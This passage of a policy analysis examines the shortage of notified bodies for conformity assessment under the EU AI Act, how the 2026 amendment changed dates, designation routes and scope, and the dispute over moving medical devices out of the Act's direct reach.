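Team-NB became more alarmed during 2025. In April it warned of backlogs and a possible "major disruption" of the market for medical-device software, but the same paper predicted "a smooth building of capacities" on the AI Act. Both statements can be true if the obstacle is mainly legal. Team-NB argued that notified bodies had assessed AI in medical devices for years, so they already had much of the expertise and mainly lacked a law under which to apply. At the conference, BSI gave a less optimistic account of staffing.

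By October the emphasis had moved to money. Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence*, a letter to the Commission about the planned simplification of digital law, said that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act. It said manufacturers were sending in incomplete files, which the bodies then had to review again. Team-NB asked for clear rules on billing for repeated tests, incomplete documentation and delays caused by the manufacturer. It also asked for full reimbursement or compensation for the bodies' costs, so that none would have to close for economic reasons.

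Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported the warning in the trade press and pointed out that Team-NB's members had been through a similar process under the medical-device rules. That experience means they know the subject well, but they also sell the service they are defending. Using existing designations would spare them a second application and give them an advantage over newcomers. Full compensation would shift the risk of their investment to someone else, and the letter includes no figures that would help the Commission judge the size of that risk. Team-NB also questioned how detailed the qualification requirements for specialists need to be. Looser requirements would produce more assessors, but those assessors might be less able to find faults.

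Team-NB's warning about the number of notified bodies has independent support. Nannini and colleagues, who don't certify medical devices, found no designated bodies, and the EU's legislators acknowledged in the 2026 amendment that the national frameworks for conformity assessment were late. The case for compensation has no such support. Letting a body bill a manufacturer for a badly prepared file seems reasonable and would also give manufacturers a reason to prepare better ones, but guaranteeing that no notified body ever loses money is much harder to defend.

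### The medical-device precedent

The EU had a similar shortage after the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 replaced older directives and required every notified body to get a new designation. The first designation came in January 2019, about 20 months after the regulation entered into force. By January 2023 there were 36 designated bodies, fewer than had worked under the directives, and they had thousands of unfinished applications. Manufacturers' old certificates were due to lapse by May 2024. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, so that hospitals would not lose access to devices.

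At a conference in May 2026, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt said that notified bodies still faced a capacity bottleneck, according to RAPS. He had earlier discussed the idea of an additional code that would let medical-device bodies assess AI as well. RAPS reported that without some such solution, manufacturers could face the same problem as a few years before, when there were too few bodies to handle the new rules.

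The 2017 reform required manufacturers to recertify devices that were already on sale, which produced a huge number of applications with a single deadline. The AI Act should produce fewer, because it covers new devices, and older ones only if the manufacturer changes them significantly. Under both laws, however, national authorities must designate the bodies before the bodies can assess anything, so a late start leaves less time for both steps. The AI Act also has an added difficulty, because the same organisations must take on the new work before they have finished the old.

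### How many systems need a notified body

The shortage arguably affects few providers, because most Annex III systems go through internal control. A firm selling software for hiring, credit scoring or exam marking, for example, does not need a notified body. There seems to be no published estimate of how many systems do need one, so neither this view nor Team-NB's can be tested against a figure. The number of providers affected differs between biometric systems and medical devices.

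Biometric demand is probably small. The systems in point 1 of Annex III are specialised products, and market surveillance authorities assess the ones sold to police and migration authorities. A handful of competent notified bodies might be enough for the rest. But once the duties apply, a company with a single emotion-recognition product could not lawfully bring it to market until either a notified body or a full set of standards existed. One or two designations would make a great difference, provided they covered biometric systems.

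The volume of assessments matters much more for medical devices. Many devices contain AI, and they still need a notified body when harmonised standards are available, whereas biometric systems may not. But the notified bodies for medical devices already exist, have clients and have assessed this kind of software before. They need legal authority and more specialists, which is easier than building an industry from nothing. The 2026 amendment gives some of them temporary permission to do the work.

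This makes the 2025 figure of 20 interested bodies out of 44 more troubling. A manufacturer normally wants one notified body to assess the whole device. If the other 24 stay out, their clients with AI devices will have to move to another body that may already be fully booked, and a small manufacturer with one product is unlikely to get priority.

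## What the 2026 amendment changed, and the dispute over medical devices

The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. It came into force six days before that date. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025, after consultations in which companies and others complained that national authorities were late and that assessors and standards were lacking. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal itself, estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, and it wrote that they did not affect which AI systems the Act regulates.

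Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement by early May, when the Brussels lawyer Wery (2026) described it in *IA* as combining a postponement with the removal of double regulation. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. By then the negotiators had added changes that affect which systems the Act regulates, so the Commission's reassurance does not hold for the adopted law.

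### Fixed dates

The proposal tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. The duties would have begun six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The final text drops the decision and makes these two deadlines the starting dates, which delays the duties by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products.

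The certifier BSI (2026) had asked for fixed dates in a position paper on the proposal. It argued that standards are voluntary and nobody knows when they will be ready, so a start date that depended on them would discourage certifiers from investing in staff. It added that every delay leaves people without the Act's protections for longer. BSI benefits from a firm date on which clients must buy assessments, but its argument is consistent with the hesitation that other certifiers had already shown.

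Industry argued for more time because of cost. Without standards or guidance, each company would have had to work out for itself what compliance meant, and some would then have found nobody to certify their product. The legislators accepted this argument in the amendment's preamble. They chose the latest dates the proposal allowed, which also gave BSI the certainty it wanted. The risk is that the duties will begin on those dates even if standards or assessors are still missing.

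### Easier routes to designation

The new Article 28(8), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a company seek designation under both the AI Act and a Section A product law with a single application and a unified assessment. Bodies already designated under a product law can use the same procedure. A body with designations under several of these laws needs only one AI Act designation to cover them all.

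However, the procedure is available only if the product law provides for it. BSI pointed out that the Medical Devices Regulation does not, because its Article 38(2) ties an application to the assessment activities defined in that regulation. The preamble to the amendment mentions medical devices as an example but repeats the condition. Medical-device certifiers may therefore be unable to use the procedure until legislators change medical-device law.

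The negotiators also added Article 28(9), which could help in countries with no AI authority. Under this article, the authority that notifies bodies under a product law also handles the single application, unless the member state chooses another authority. A certifier in such a country would at least have somewhere to apply, but only if the product law allows the single application.

Certifiers can still reuse documents from earlier designations. BSI expected this to save them little, since they must show new skills, such as how to test data sets. BSI wanted authorities to treat AI Act designation as an extension of an existing one and to examine only what was new. The final text partly adopts this approach by requiring the unified assessment to build on existing procedures and avoid needless duplication, but the assessment must still ensure that a certifier meets all the requirements of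 both laws.

Annex XIV introduces codes that define what each body may assess. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to types of AI technology. A body that assesses face identification for a stadium would need AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and probably AIH 0204 (machine learning on images and video). A body that assesses the X-ray software would need AIP 0111 (medical devices) instead of the biometric code.

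A small specialist can therefore apply for a narrow scope. For providers, the total number of designated bodies matters less than whether one of them holds the right combination of codes. The boundaries between some codes are also unclear. One code covers systems based on general-purpose AI models, while another covers emerging technologies not covered elsewhere, "including Agentic AI". Many AI agents run on general-purpose models, so a body that wants to assess them might need both codes. The Commission can revise the list of codes without a new law.

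These measures mostly help certifiers that already work under a product law. A new firm that wants to assess only emotion-recognition software gains the codes and some extra time, but its clients' duties begin eight months before those of device manufacturers.

### An interim power that may end too early

For an interim period, the amendment also lets bodies notified under Section A product laws assess the AI in products covered by those laws. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

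| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force and the 18-month interim period begins |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for product-law bodies to apply for AI Act designation |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for Annex I products |

The interim period ends about six months before August 2028, when manufacturers of Annex I products first need an AI assessment. During that period, the power is useful mainly to manufacturers who want to be ready early, and it may have expired by the time the rest need an assessor.

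It is unclear whether medical-device bodies' interim power to assess AI expires. Recital 18 in the European Union's official text describes a power that lasts 18 months, but Article 43(3) gives it no end date and sets only a deadline for applying for designation. If a body applies in January 2028 and its authority takes a year to decide, under the recital the body would have to stop assessing AI until it is designated, but under the article it could arguably continue. A recital cannot override a binding article, which favours the longer power, but a cautious authority might still follow the recital. The introduction to Annex XIV adds to the doubt, because it allows only bodies designated under the AI Act to carry out assessments and does not mention the interim power.

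It is also uncertain which bodies qualify. An authority must already have checked, under the product law, that the body meets the AI Act's conditions on independence, impartiality, integrity and competent staff. BSI saw little difficulty with the first three. But authorities had checked whether a device body's staff understood medical devices, not AI, because the AI Act did not exist at the time. The final text accepts the existing notification as evidence but does not settle whether a check that did not cover AI is enough.

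BSI wanted firm dates for its clients but a more flexible deadline for the designation of certifiers, including itself, so that they would not have to rush. The legislators kept the designation deadline. BSI's two requests were compatible, since a rushed designation could produce weak assessors, but a flexible deadline would also have let certifiers put off the investment.

### Would designation come too late?

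In May 2026, Team-NB predicted that designation would probably come too late for medical devices. It argued that designation could start only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Team-NB complained that a one-year extension did not make up for the almost two years that legislators had left largely unused.

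Recital 18 contradicts part of this forecast, because it allows bodies to apply for designation at any time during and after the 18 months. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, and the Annex XIV codes have been in force since July 2026. In the nine member states that had both authorities by June 2026, the Act does not require bodies to wait until 2027. Team-NB has a stronger case elsewhere, because a right to apply is little use without an authority to decide on the application.

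The medical-device precedent also supports Team-NB's concern about timing. The first designation under the 2017 regulation came about 20 months after that regulation entered into force. Twenty months from the amendment's entry into force would be late March 2028, which would leave only four months for assessments before the Annex I duties begin. If work starts only in early 2027, the same interval would put the first designation in autumn 2028, after those duties have begun. Designation could be faster this time because many applicants already have experienced staff and audited procedures.

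The consequences of a late designation depend heavily on whether the interim power lets bodies continue while their applications are pending. If it does, a delay is mostly an administrative problem, but otherwise manufacturers could be without an assessor just when the duties begin.

### Fewer products that need an AI assessment

The amendment also reduces the number of assessments by revising the definition of a safety component. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but software that only shortens waiting times normally would not. Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety remains a safety component even if the provider calls it a convenience feature.

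The effect on medical devices may be small, because an AI system can also be high-risk when it is itself the regulated product. A program that diagnoses disease from scans is often a medical device in its own right, and in that case the meaning of "safety component" doesn't affect whether it is high-risk.

Under another new rule, a product's need for outside assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk if that assessment is required only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. For example, a wireless household gadget would not need an AI assessment merely because a laboratory has to check its radio signals.

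The Commission had proposed to keep the existing condition that ties manufacturers' choice of procedure to AI standards. The negotiators added that a manufacturer need not choose outside assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system". The two rules are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are missing. Under the condition, a lift manufacturer that has followed every lift standard would still need a notified body solely because of the AI. The specific condition probably prevails, but the new sentence gives manufacturers an argument against it.

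Products already on the market can also avoid assessment. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties begin may keep selling that model without new certification as long as its design does not change significantly. This reduces the rush for assessors in 2028 but rewards companies that launch a product just before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

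In the largest change in scope, the negotiators moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Certifiers of industrial robots no longer need designation under the AI Act, although the Machinery Regulation's rules on outside assessment remain. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

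### Assessments for the AI Office

The amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first group has exceptions, notably for Annex I products, so in practice the new assessment rule mainly concerns biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition tool that a model developer builds on its own model.

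The AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale. The proposal would have let the Commission do the work itself or entrust it to notified bodies, but under the final text it "shall entrust" the work to bodies designated under the AI Act, which act on its behalf. BSI had asked for such a guaranteed role, arguing that the AI Office lacked the resources to do everything. The change may also leave no fallback if no designated body has the right biometric code, because the text does not clearly allow the Commission's own staff to do the assessment.

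The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. If the Commission chooses the body, as the wording suggests, the provider can no longer look for a lenient one, although the body's income still comes from the company it assesses. BSI had also asked how the Commission would select bodies, and whether a positive result would lead to the CE marking or to a separate authorisation. The final text sets no selection criteria and does not specify the status of the result.

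### Access to data sets

BSI's most serious objection to the proposal was that notified bodies assessing Annex I products would no longer be allowed to review or test data sets, so biased or incomplete data might go unnoticed. BSI drew this conclusion from the Commission's new wording of Article 43(3), which left out the list of Annex VII points on data, tests and model access and referred only to "Assessment of the quality management system set out in Article 17 and Annex VII".

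The Commission's sentence was ambiguous, since it could also mean that all of Annex VII applied. Even so, it would have given an assessor a weak basis for demanding the data from a reluctant manufacturer. The final text restores every point that BSI listed, so an assessor of X-ray software can check whether the training images include enough patients of different ages, where age is relevant to the software's task.

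### Moving medical devices out of the Act's direct reach

Medical devices could lose this protection again. On 16 December 2025, four weeks after the AI proposal, the Commission proposed a separate reform of medical-device law. The reform's title, as given in a summary by Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), shows that it would also amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. It would move the regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, from Section A to Section B. The stated aim, according to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*, is uniform and coherent rules for devices that contain AI. The July amendment left both regulations in Section A, so the separate reform will decide whether they move.

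Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV certifiers, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This criticism suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B or something close to it. The reform still needs the agreement of the full Parliament and the Council before it becomes law.

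The case for the move is that devices already have their own demanding law. Manufacturers would have one set of rules, and their notified bodies would not need a second designation. Team-NB warned that keeping devices directly under the AI Act might make an entirely new designation unavoidable, which would be a burden while assessors are scarce. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a conference also called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products. Machinery provides a precedent for the move.

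BSI opposed moving any law from Section A to Section B. It argued that the AI Act would lose its common structure, that notified bodies and harmonised standards would matter less, and that much would depend on the Commission's later amendments for each sector. BSI and the TÜV certifiers have a commercial interest in outside checks, but the concern about later amendments does not depend on that interest. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to Section B products, so patients would be protected only by the rules that legislators or the Commission wrote into medical-device law, and only once those rules applied.

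Team-NB, which also represents certifiers, saw no difference for developers between the two sections, because the AI requirements would move into the general safety and performance requirements for devices. That may be right about what a manufacturer must do, but it does not address what an assessor may check. For machinery, the Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. It does not have to carry over Annex VII, which gives assessors an explicit right to inspect training data. If the medical reform follows that model, a manufacturer could still have to use suitable training data while its assessor loses that right.

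The July amendment already contains a less drastic remedy for double regulation. It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where Section A laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties. This could spare device manufacturers duplicate paperwork and preserve the assessor's access to data. But notified bodies would still need the second designation, so the remedy addresses the manufacturers' complaint better than the shortage of assessors.

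The unfinished reform gives notified bodies another reason to wait. A body that certifies medical devices must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, but it may not need the designation if devices move to Section B before the duties begin in August 2028. If it waits and the reform fails, it will have lost much of the time the amendment gave it.
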